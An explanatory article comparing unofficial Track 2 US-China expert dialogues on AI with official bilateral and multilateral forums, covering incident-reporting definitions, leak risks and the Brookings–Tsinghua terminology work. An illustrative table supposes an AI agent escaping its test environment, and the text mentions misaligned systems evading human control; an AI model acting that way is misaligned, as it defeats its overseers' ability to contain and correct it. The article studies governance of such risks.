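# Track 2 expert dialogues on AI compared with official bilateral and multilateral forums

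## What is a Track 2 dialogue, and what is claimed for it?

Track 2 diplomacy is unofficial contact between experts, scientists and former officials from countries whose governments are at odds, or find a subject hard to discuss. Participants usually know their governments' thinking, and some once helped form it, but they do not speak for their governments. The American foreign service officer Joseph Montville is generally credited with the name, which he used in 1981 for unofficial dialogues meant to help resolve conflicts. According to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, he worried that fellow diplomats risked missing an important development outside their profession. An earlier example is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms control.

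Artificial intelligence is now a regular subject of Track 2 dialogues, especially those between Americans and Chinese. Supporters believe that unofficial experts discuss technical matters in more detail than diplomats do, and that this improves governments' own talks.

### Who attends, who pays and what comes out

Track 1 is official diplomacy. Diplomats, ministers and heads of government attend, each government chooses and pays for its own delegation, and what they sign can bind their states. Under the definitions in *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, a non-profit that runs unofficial dialogues itself), Track 1 includes negotiations between two governments and most negotiations at the United Nations. A bilateral meeting on AI and a UN process on AI are therefore both Track 1, even if they work very differently.

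No serving officials take part in a Track 2 meeting, and the organisers, typically a think tank or university on each side, choose whom to invite. One example is the US-China dialogue on the digital economy, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convened for the eighth time in October 2025, in Beijing. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association, the dean of Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits and the dean of an institute that studies the World Trade Organization. After four days the two sides issued the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025), a set of non-binding recommendations to the two governments.

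Track 1.5 dialogues bring together outside experts and serving officials, who attend in a private capacity. The best-documented case is a nuclear dialogue between the United States and China that met 22 times between 2004 and 2019 (Roberts, *Taking Stock*, 2020). Active-duty officers of China's missile forces eventually joined. Organisers opened each round by reminding participants that they spoke for themselves and should not quote one another by name. Even so, Santoro and Gromoll, two regular participants, recall in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) that nobody on either side thought they could speak with complete freedom. The format is still in use. In August 2026, Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society, with AI on the agenda (MLex, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*,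 2026).

*Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010) explains that some practitioners define the tracks by activity, so that any direct contact aimed at a settlement is track I whoever runs it, and that one scheme has nine tracks. Defining them by who takes part is simpler and more common, but it leaves out two things that matter for AI.

First, "unofficial" can mean different things for Chinese and American participants. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than their American counterparts. These connections may limit what the Chinese participants can say, and they affect how others interpret it. They may also give those participants more direct access to officials.

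The experts in a Track 2 dialogue need not be technical experts. According to *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024), most participants in recent AI Track 2 dialogues were foreign policy and military professionals, and few came from science or industry. Such a group may understand escalation very well but know rather little about how to test a model.

Private foundations pay for some of this work. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Governments also pay for some of it. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the nuclear dialogue over 15 years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting, which is cheap by the standards of defence budgets. The source of the money affects how outsiders receive the results. Guest and colleagues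 noted that Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because so much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

### What supporters claim

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, supports this claim. Its *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes regular meetings of American and Chinese experts as now being "essential forums for candid, technical discussions" about AI safety, military uses of AI and ways to reduce the dangers, especially when the two governments have little room to talk officially. The report adds that consensus statements from Track 2 meetings "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations".

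Participants tend to make stronger claims for Track 2. Those at the October 2025 meeting in Beijing agreed that it was often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on issues that the two governments were not addressing. They also wanted it to supply a "technical menu" for official negotiators, though they used that phrase about 6G wireless standards, not AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, asserted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had drawn on statements from one series of scientists' dialogues when writing policy. In an interview for NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan credited "years of quiet dialogue" in Track 2 with making possible the 2024 understanding between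 Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The ITU offers little evidence for these claims. To support its claim that the talks are candid and technical, it cites Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from one of the two institutions that run the dialogue. For its claim that the talks influence negotiations, it cites *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries to find subjects on which future talks might make progress. That method can find common ground, but it cannot show that a statement drafted in unofficial talks changed anything in official ones.

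The ITU also describes dialogues as having focused on compute thresholds (limits based on the amount of computing used to train a model), model registration and risk evaluation. For this it cites the guide by Guest and colleagues, who proposed such measures as topics worth discussing and said they had limited experience with safety dialogues. The ITU may still be right, but its report is better read as a clear statement of what supporters believe than as evidence for it.

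### Two claims, not one

One claim is that unofficial talks are more detailed than official ones. The other is that this detail reaches governments and deepens official discussion. The ITU's word "informed" makes the second claim ambiguous. An official who skims a two-page memo is better informed, but official discussion gets deeper only if officials then discuss definitions, thresholds or tests they would otherwise have left out.

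The nuclear dialogue became detailed but did not lead to official talks. The two sides spent four to five years reaching a common understanding of basic concepts. Chinese participants objected even to the word "deterrence", which to them suggested blackmail. They later became willing to disagree with one another in front of the Americans, and Santoro and Gromoll thought a few of their papers ground-breaking. An essential goal of the series was to lay a foundation for official talks, and after Presidents Obama and Xi met in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend such talks to Beijing. Beijing continued to refuse, and in 2019 the American side suspended the series, partly for that reason.

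The transfer partly succeeded. American officials attended, and the US government learned things about Chinese thinking that it could not easily have learned elsewhere, which is why Santoro and Gromoll judged the money well spent. But there was never a sustained official discussion that this detail could have deepened.

Like unwillingness at the top, deniability can cause the second claim to fail while the first holds. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that Track 2 is a safe place to explore ideas because governments have "total deniability" about the results. That is true, but a government that can deny a result can also ignore it without consequence.

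A detailed test protocol is also not much use to a ministry with nobody to run it. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (Asia Society, 2026) reports that neither Washington nor Beijing yet has an institutional set-up that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. Without agencies able to test models and define thresholds, the briefing concluded, endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

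Practitioners know about this problem. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), stresses what it calls transfer mechanisms: confidential briefings and memos to officials, speeches and op-eds for the public, and above all participants whom officials already listen to.

The second claim can also be partly true without the first. Sarah Beran was the top China official on the US National Security Council when Beijing cut off military talks in 2022. She told NPR that the American side floated ideas in Track 2 dialogues about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics, and then took them back into formal channels. Those ideas were about arranging meetings, so the example is not evidence that the technical depth of Track 2 discussions carries over into official talks.

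### Comparative advantage

Unofficial experts may currently be better at technical discussion than officials. Supporters of Track 2 often argue as if this must be so, but governments can send engineers. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, urged both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts, and participants in the October 2025 dialogue also wanted more technical experts on government delegations. Even if both governments took this advice and their delegations became better at technical work than any think tank, there could still be a good case for leaving much of that work to Track 2.

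The reason is comparative advantage, an idea from economics. A forum has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other valuable work to do it than another forum would, even if it isn't the best at the task. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Each meeting day, a forum can do either task or split the day between them.

| Invented output per meeting day | Technical points clarified | Binding commitments settled |
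|---|---|---|
| Official forum | 6 | 3 |
| Unofficial forum | 4 | 0 |

The unofficial forum is worse at both tasks, since it clarifies fewer points in a day and cannot bind anyone. But when the official forum spends a day clarifying six points, it gives up the three commitments it could have made that day, or half a commitment per point. The unofficial forum gives up no commitments when it clarifies points, because it could not have made any.

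Suppose an official forum meets for ten days a year, an unofficial one meets for six, and 24 technical points need clarifying. If officials clarify the points themselves, that takes four days and leaves six, enough for 18 commitments. If the unofficial forum clarifies all 24 points in its six days, officials can spend all ten of theirs on commitments and reach 30. The unofficial forum therefore makes 12 more commitments possible, even though it clarifies points more slowly than officials do and makes no commitments itself.

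This works only if the clarified points reach officials. If officials hear of only half of them, they must spend two days redoing the other 12 themselves, and they end up with 24 commitments. If they hear of none, they are back at 18, however good the unofficial work was. In this example, each unofficial day is worth two commitments multiplied by the share of its output that officials take up. Comparative advantage is therefore a reason to divide the work, but the value of doing so depends entirely on the second of the two claims.

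The comparative advantage argument also assumes that officials' time is the scarce resource. Edelman thinks people in government do not have time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies of every element. But lack of time was not why China declined official nuclear talks. If two governments meet with no intention of committing to anything, they gain nothing from the time Track 2 saves them and might as well clarify the technical points themselves. If they do not meet at all, Track 2 may be the only forum available, which can be an excellent reason to use it but is a different reason from comparative advantage.

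Some technical subjects belong in official talks instead. Evaluating models for dangerous capabilities was one of the most technical items on Siddiqui and colleagues' list, but they assigned it to talks between governments because it touches on national security. They suggested emerging or novel approaches to safety and governance for Track 2.

### A yardstick for technical depth

Nearly everyone who describes a dialogue as technical helped to run it or sat in it. Comparing forums therefore calls for something that an outsider can check. The yardstick used from here on is this reference's own and has no standing in the literature. It has five markers:

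- compared definitions, where the sides set out what each means by a term, whether or not they settle on one meaning
- numerical thresholds, meaning a figure at which something follows, such as an amount of training compute above which a developer must notify a regulator
- test methods, in enough detail that somebody else could run the test
- verification procedures, by which one side could check that the other is doing what it promised
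- named working arrangements, which specify who tells whom, and when

A marker counts only if the published record contains the thing itself, not just a call for it. In October 2025 the participants in the digital economy dialogue observed that the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, and does not correspond exactly to American usage of "AI security", which centres on weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. This counts as a compared definition. The participants also urged the two governments to begin talks on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods", but described no method, and they wanted a high-level dialogue on loss of control without naming a contact or a date. On AI their document contains no numerical threshold or verification procedure, so it scores one out of five.

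The score is crude because it doesn't account for difficulty or quality. Agreeing on a verification procedure is far harder than comparing two definitions, but each counts once, and a badly chosen threshold counts as much as a good one.

The bigger weakness is confidentiality. Most of these meetings are private, and only what is published about them can be scored. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to let participants use what they hear without revealing who said it, and treated a published summary as optional. Some of the reports from the nuclear dialogue remain unpublished. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who took part in several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly when they need not reach a consensus that would become public. If she is right, the frankest meetings may produce the least published material and score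 nothing. Official talks are also hard to score, because a government's readout, its short public summary of a meeting, can reduce a day of detailed argument to a few sentences. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that a discussion went deep, but a low one may only mean that nobody published the details.

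## Why might unofficial experts go into more detail than officials, and what do they give up?

Samm Sacks told NPR that the private AI meetings she joined were candid, with no public consensus to reach, and "very substantive". She heard "a sense of shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI". A serving official would probably not say that to a rival, because the rival could exploit it.

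Her account is good evidence of candour, but experts can be frank about how worried they are without describing any tests. Some of the conditions that make people candid in unofficial meetings also help them discuss technical detail, while others mostly help them get on with one another.

### Why people speak more freely

An official at a bilateral meeting has instructions, and the other side can quote whatever he says as his government's position. If he wonders aloud whether a near miss is worth reporting, his counterparts may record it as a concession. An unofficial expert can offer the same thought as a hypothesis and drop it later. Guest and colleagues wanted organisers to use this freedom by running meetings as joint analysis instead of negotiation. They also recommended technical sessions, because technical problems more often have a right answer that people can work towards together.

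However, an expert without instructions may have little idea what his government would accept, and he risks nothing by agreeing to something. Some experts are also less free to speak than others. Karman Lucero argued in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (2024) that few AI experts and technology executives in China now dare to contradict national policy, although developers, academics and regulators there still argue constantly in private. If he is right, Chinese participants should say more in a closed meeting than in a public one, but they will probably still be more careful than the Americans.

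The ban on attributing remarks, usually called the Chatham House Rule, helps people speak freely and makes a good proposal less likely to become controversial because of who made it. But it offers participants little protection from their own governments. Guest and colleagues thought hiding participants' names from officials was neither possible nor desirable.

Anonymity also makes the results harder to use. A reader who learns that "a participant" considers some test unreliable cannot tell whether that person built the test or only read about it. Guest and colleagues accepted that confidentiality can damage accountability. They considered confidentiality worthwhile for expert dialogues, but thought it might do more harm than good in meetings between governments.

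Officials drafting a communiqué tend to look for wording vague enough for both governments to accept, whereas experts with no joint text to publish can leave a disagreement unresolved and discuss its causes. Some organisers still publish a consensus text, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner do after their digital economy dialogue. Experts who publish nothing give up the benefits of a public summary. As Guest and colleagues pointed out, such a summary lets each country see that the other's experts are worried, which makes it harder for either to skip safety measures on the assumption that the other will. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the published summary, which it could hardly have done if the scientists had kept their conclusions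 private.

Organisers can also choose subjects on which governments are still undecided, which Brookings counts among the strengths of its dialogue with Tsinghua. Edelman, who takes part in that dialogue, said Chinese contacts had raised the danger of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but he thought it "a pretty tall order" for Presidents Trump and Xi to discuss something so sensitive. Official agendas are deliberately narrower. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of their AI talks. This is sensible, because the governments might otherwise spend the whole meeting on export controls, but somebody still has to consider how those subjects affect safety.

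The same freedom lets a group spend years on proposals that no government would consider. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026), the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel reported a small poll in which seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety, rated twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly everything. The poll can't show which group is right, because the sample was small and came from Kimmel's contacts and referrals, and bad experiences in past talks may have made the former officials too pessimistic. But they know how proposals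 fail, and a dialogue without such people may not discover a proposal's problems until after writing it.

Specialist participants probably contribute most to technical depth. Governments choose their own delegations, often with rank and ministry in mind, while an organiser can invite whoever knows most about the subject. Guest and colleagues envisaged a meeting made up mainly of people with a technical background in AI. Dialogues often fall short of this, and inviting companies doesn't necessarily help. Sceptics told Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (2026), an applied research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, that companies typically send policy or diplomatic staff instead of the engineers who design the systems.

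When the same people keep meeting, they can stop explaining their terms and start arguing about substance. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, said that during seven years of dialogue with Tsinghua, some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, but sudden jumps in productivity followed. The trust they build is personal, however. Guest and colleagues warned that it suffers when a participant's institution does the opposite of what he argued for, so participants need to understand how little influence the others may have. A settled group also has fewer places for new people. This matters more in AI than in most fields, since somebody invited in 2019 for expertise in image recognition may have little to add about autonomous agents in 2026.

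Governments can copy some of these conditions in official forums, at least when they want exploratory talk. Edelman served for years in a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, whose members tried to anticipate where policy was going and to reach common understandings. Governments could then adopt some of the group's work or decline to.

### Working one question through three rooms

Any arrangement for the United States and China to warn each other about AI accidents would have to define which incidents are serious enough to report. Unofficial expert dialogues and official forums can each settle only part of that question.

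Unofficial experts can find out where the disagreements are. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed AI incidents behind closed doors in London, as described in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026). Some came from governments and national AI safety institutes, so the session was closer to Track 1.5 than to pure Track 2. They identified three disputes about the definition:

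- whether an incident requires actual harm, or also includes near misses and hazards
- whether it covers only accidents and malfunctions, or also the deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended
- whether it must be a single event, or can be a gradual effect such as widespread job losses

The participants did not settle these disputes, and the organisers said the ideas they published were not a consensus. The list is useful to anyone who has to draft a definition, though a diplomat might regard the lack of agreement as a failure.

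Experts can also propose an answer. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US and China had no dedicated channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, suggested creating one for voluntary notifications between the two governments. It defined an incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response. The invented cases below show how much the wording matters.

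| Invented case | If only actual harm counts | If near misses also count | Under Elmgren and Koh's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes its test environment, but staff stop it before it does any damage | No | Yes | Probably not, since the staff have dealt with it |
| Criminals use a voice-cloning system, which works as designed, to defraud thousands of people | Yes, if misuse counts | Yes, if misuse counts | Doubtful: misuse counts, but this may not call for an urgent large-scale response |
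| Criminals take over an AI system and use it to shut down power grids in several countries | Yes, if misuse counts | Yes, if misuse counts | Yes |
| Automation puts millions of people out of work over three years | Only if gradual harm counts | Only if gradual harm counts | No, because it is not a discrete event |

The escaped agent is the hardest case because engineers learn a great deal from near misses, but a government may not want to tell a rival about one, since the report would reveal what its country's models can do. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from formally notifying a designated authority of a particular incident. A similar split could ease the problem here, with near misses shared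 in routine exchanges, without the details of the model, and the emergency channel kept for events that cannot wait.

A good unofficial group could work all this out, test it on twenty difficult cases and draft a form in both languages. It could also suggest a figure for "large-scale", which Elmgren and Koh's definition does not contain. But it could not make either government fill in the form. Drafting also cannot settle which incidents belong in the channel. Elmgren and Koh want to keep out clearly hostile acts by states, but in the first hours of a cyberattack often nobody knows who is responsible. Deciding whether to treat it as an accident, a crime or an attack requires intelligence that unofficial experts do not have.

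Officials meeting bilaterally could adopt the definition, name the offices that send and receive notifications, and decide what to do when responsibility is unclear. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue between the governments and lists shared definitions first among its tasks, before notification procedures and post-incident reviews. China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan already covers AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so its officials would have something to build on.

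The two sides might still struggle to agree on what terms mean. Kimmel noted that Xi's July 2026 call for "secure and controllable" AI could refer to protecting users or to protecting China's technology from foreigners. An agreement to report a loss of "control" would mean little if the two sides defined control differently.

Officials also cannot share information about incidents that nobody has reported to them. As of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI. American states have begun to introduce their own requirements. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes a Californian law that covers stolen model weights and loss of control, and a New York law that gives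 companies about 72 hours to report an incident. The telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. If a company used its full 72 hours and Washington then used that link, Beijing could hear about the incident five days after it happened. Elmgren and Koh acknowledged that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argued for starting on the channel anyway because it would take time to set up.

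A multilateral body has no "other side", so it would approach the question differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, needed a definition that many governments could use to collect comparable reports. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* therefore set out to define incidents and hazards "without being overly prescriptive". An expert group reviewed drafts between July and October 2022, and the paper came out in May 2024. A related OECD article, *Name it to tame it*, argues that complete definitions should capture all aspects of harm, including its scale, whether it can be reversed and whether it might happen again.

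This breadth helps with statistics, but it would be a problem on an emergency line, where the person on duty needs to know whether to pick up the phone. The OECD's work could still give the two governments a vocabulary, and Elmgren and Koh recommended drawing on its reporting framework for the notification form. But China is not an OECD member and may not want to adopt terms it had no vote on. Washington and Beijing would also still have to decide how much they are prepared to tell each other.

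### What unofficial talks lack

Unofficial experts most obviously lack authority. As Edelman said, "we are not the government." The survey by Ebner and colleagues suggests that the most trusted people often have the least power. Its 17 respondents, who included diplomats, technical experts and staff of international organisations, rated academics and researchers highest on qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information, at 3.67 out of 5, and private companies lowest, at 2.54. But they also thought that researchers and civil society groups lacked the influence to change much, while companies controlled the models.

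Unofficial experts also lack access to classified information. An intelligence agency may learn quickly that a foreign government caused an apparent accident, while members of a Track 2 dialogue still have only news reports. The GCSP article predicts that some evaluations of AI models will remain classified, while scientists standardise others for open international use. Unofficial experts can help with the open evaluations, but they may not know which dangers the classified ones have revealed.

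Unofficial experts also cannot enforce anything, though official talks have less of an advantage here than one might expect. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel described the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A better definition might have helped, and unofficial experts could have worked on one. But even a precise promise would depend on governments, because only they can impose sanctions or grant access to the evidence.

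Unofficial experts also give up public accountability. Nobody elects the participants in a Track 2 dialogue, and outsiders usually cannot find out what they argued. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate, because otherwise it might have looked like a secretive meeting of scientists whose conclusions "everybody had to live with". But Asilomar was an easier case because, by Guest and colleagues' count, only 12 of its 139 participants came from institutions in countries not allied with the United States. An American-Chinese dialogue that let in the press would lose much of the candour that is the reason for holding it.

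### Going into detail without leaking secrets

Two papers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave organisers early guidance on what to discuss. In the first, from October 2023, Guest and colleagues concentrated on dialogues about catastrophic accidents with "misaligned" AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Participants would come from at least American and Chinese institutions. None would be official representatives, and most would have technical training. The researchers based their advice on earlier meetings (Pugwash, Asilomar and some cross-cultural AI workshops), handbooks for Track 2 organisers and their own judgement. The handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, often between groups within a country, so some of the advice may not apply to AI dialogues.

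Guest and colleagues suggested discussing licensing for the training of the most capable models, testing models before release and tracking large clusters of AI chips. They also proposed discussing safety practices for AI companies that had won 98% support in a survey of 51 experts by Schuett and colleagues. As far as Guest and colleagues could tell, all of those experts were in the West, and the survey described the practices in abstract terms, which may explain why nearly everyone agreed. An unofficial meeting is a good place to ask whether Chinese experts also agree and what each practice would involve in detail.

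Guest and colleagues listed three ways a dialogue could do harm. Participants might come away more excited than worried about powerful AI. They might lose influence at home because others see them as consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. Or they might pass on knowledge of how to build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues thought this last risk was easy to exaggerate, since researchers who want to share such knowledge can already publish it.

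The second paper, *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), takes leaks more seriously and separates two kinds. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models safer because developers can steer them better, but it also makes them more useful, including to a rival. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced offensive or dual-use capabilities already are.

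Experts can reveal secrets indirectly and without meaning to. If an engineer mentions that his company has started testing a model for a particular dangerous ability, others may conclude that the model could have it. If a group keeps returning to AI-designed biological weapons, others may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that somebody has seen progress in that area.

Guest and Williams therefore recommended topics that carry less risk. Participants could compare company practices and national regulation, discuss "red lines" that developers should not cross, and consider how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries. They could examine published research on how accidents might happen. They could also share methods for keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another, detecting abnormal behavior, and testing for abilities that would help a misaligned system evade human control.

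Fear of leaks limits how deep these talks can go, however candid the participants are. Guest and Williams acknowledged several times that many of the conversations would be more productive if people could draw on unpublished information, such as safety problems in unreleased models, but that this would also make leaks more likely. They did not say how much leakage a given safety benefit would justify. A dialogue that stays entirely within the published literature avoids this risk and can still add something to reading the papers, though sceptics may reasonably ask what. Papers rarely explain why a rule failed in practice or what a regulator misunderstood, and two experts can find out in an hour that they have been using one word for different things.

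RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggested that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting instead. Respondents to Ebner and colleagues' survey similarly judged capacity building, incident reporting and shared classifications of risk the most feasible areas for cooperation, and sharing advanced model details or computing power the least feasible.

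Track 2 experts can do detailed technical work without discussing model internals. An incident-reporting arrangement, for example, needs definitions, thresholds and named contacts, and experts can work on all of these without discussing how to train a model. The conflict between detail and secrecy is sharpest in testing, because a method that others can run may also reveal what the tester was worried about.

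### Objections and replies

Participants with close ties to their governments may simply repeat official positions, which leaves little reason to meet. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the members of one series as influential experts "with close government ties". But such ties also give a dialogue a route to officials, and hearing an informed person explain why a government holds its position can be useful. A better test of a dialogue is whether participants ever depart from official positions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told NPR that he was hearing Chinese participants admit for the first time that they were "not at parity" in some areas of AI and still wanted to talk. That doesn't sound much like an official position, although it would also be convenient to tell Americans who worry about losing their lead.

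A second complaint is that organisers invite people who already agree with them. Guest and colleagues' advice makes this fairly likely, since they recommended choosing participants who are keen to cooperate on AI safety. They also advised inviting people with a range of views about the other country, so that a group is not made up entirely of hawks or of doves. Some selection is unavoidable, because a workshop full of people who reject its purpose will not define anything. But agreement within such a group does not show what governments will accept, and Kimmel's poll suggests that the gap between the two may be wide. Organisers could reduce it by asking a few experienced sceptics to criticise their drafts before sending them to officials.

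Most countries take no part in these dialogues. Elmgren and Koh defended a two-country channel, arguing that the United States and China lead in frontier AI and that fewer parties are easier to coordinate. This seems right for an emergency line, but much less so for rules that will affect other countries. Guest and colleagues thought adding countries would make a dialogue feel less like a contest between two powers. But among the ten countries that produced the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear American ally, so Beijing could easily see a wider meeting as a gathering of American allies.

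Not all experts from the missing regions see unofficial talks as the remedy. Two-thirds of Ebner and colleagues' Latin American respondents rated the effectiveness of informal diplomacy at three or lower out of five, though the percentages suggest a group of only about nine people, so this is weak evidence. One interviewee was more positive, and said such dialogues had helped to adjust details of regulation that officials might otherwise have missed. Official multilateral meetings admit more countries, but Edelman observed that "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society are not invited.

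Finally, talking can take the place of action. Kimmel noted that both governments may have reasons to "talk but do nothing", such as adding an item to an otherwise disappointing summit document, looking responsible, or delaying binding rules. He was writing about official dialogue, but unofficial dialogue is an even easier way to look busy. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who takes part in an economic dialogue run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told NPR that Track 2 talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground, but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

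Whether this does any harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If neither government was going to act, the talks have not displaced any official action and may produce a usable draft. If a regulator was ready to require incident reports but held off because experts were still discussing the definition, the talks have done harm. That regulator would do better to adopt an imperfect definition and let the experts suggest amendments.

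## How technical have unofficial dialogues on AI been?

Experts from the United States and China have compared definitions in some detail and published the results. They have published almost no numerical thresholds, test methods, verification procedures or named working arrangements, which are the other four markers of technical depth. The scores below are based only on the public record.

| Dialogue | Score out of five | Closest it came to another marker |
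|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua, 14 rounds since 2019 | 1 (definitions) | Percentages that define a "catastrophic" risk, with no consequence attached |
| US-China digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | 1 (definitions) | A recommendation to begin talks on testing methods |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, five meetings since 2023 | 0 | Red lines, with loss of market access as a possible penalty |
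| China-Europe dialogue on AI and security, 2024–25 | 0 | Two crisis scenarios |
| Thailand meeting, May 2024 | 0 | Draft testing standards, which participants described but did not quote |
| Private meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, summer 2026 | 0 | None known |
| US-China Track 1.5 dialogue, August 2026 | 0 | None known |

The zeros mean different things. The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety chose to publish broad statements. The people who met in Thailand may have discussed much more than definitions, but the evidence is what two of them told a reporter.

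### Brookings and Tsinghua

In July 2019 Tsinghua University held a session on AI at an international forum. Brookings then asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister about a regular dialogue on AI and national security, and the Brookings and Chinese teams first met that October. Participants described these beginnings in a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs the Chinese side. The teams have met about twice a year, usually in third countries and online during the pandemic, and had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

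Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, has led the American team. Other participants include Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution; Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cybersecurity; and Chris Meserole, who now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Most of those who have spoken publicly about the dialogue come from security policy, not engineering, which fits Xu and Sun's complaint about AI dialogues in general.

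Brookings reported that by early 2024 the teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024.

The word "appropriate" leaves much open, as the two teams' definitions of "meaningful human control" show. The American experts adopted a three-part definition: operators make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful; and proper design, testing and training give them effective control. In CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts noted that the phrase is not an official military term. They took it to mean that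 humans confirm what the system is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and just before it strikes.

Suppose an officer spends an hour approving 80 targets chosen by an AI system, or 45 seconds on each. A human has confirmed every strike, which seems to satisfy the Chinese definition, but the officer may not know enough about each target to satisfy the American one. Suppose instead that a well-informed commander sends a thoroughly tested drone to destroy any air-defence radar it finds in a certain area. This could satisfy the American definition, but it would fail the Chinese one if nobody confirmed the individual targets. Both teams could therefore support human control while disagreeing about which weapons are under it.

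Sun Chenghao, a participant from CISS, recognised the problem of the hurried officer in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by members of both teams. Sun wrote that in many systems with a human nominally in charge, the human's role is "reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight".

### How the glossary worked

Early in the dialogue, participants found that they could not be sure what the other side meant by basic terms. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, which dealt with lethality, unmanned systems, weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, autonomy versus automation, and human-machine interaction. Each team brought definitions that its own government's agencies had published, and the two sides compared them without trying to agree on shared ones.

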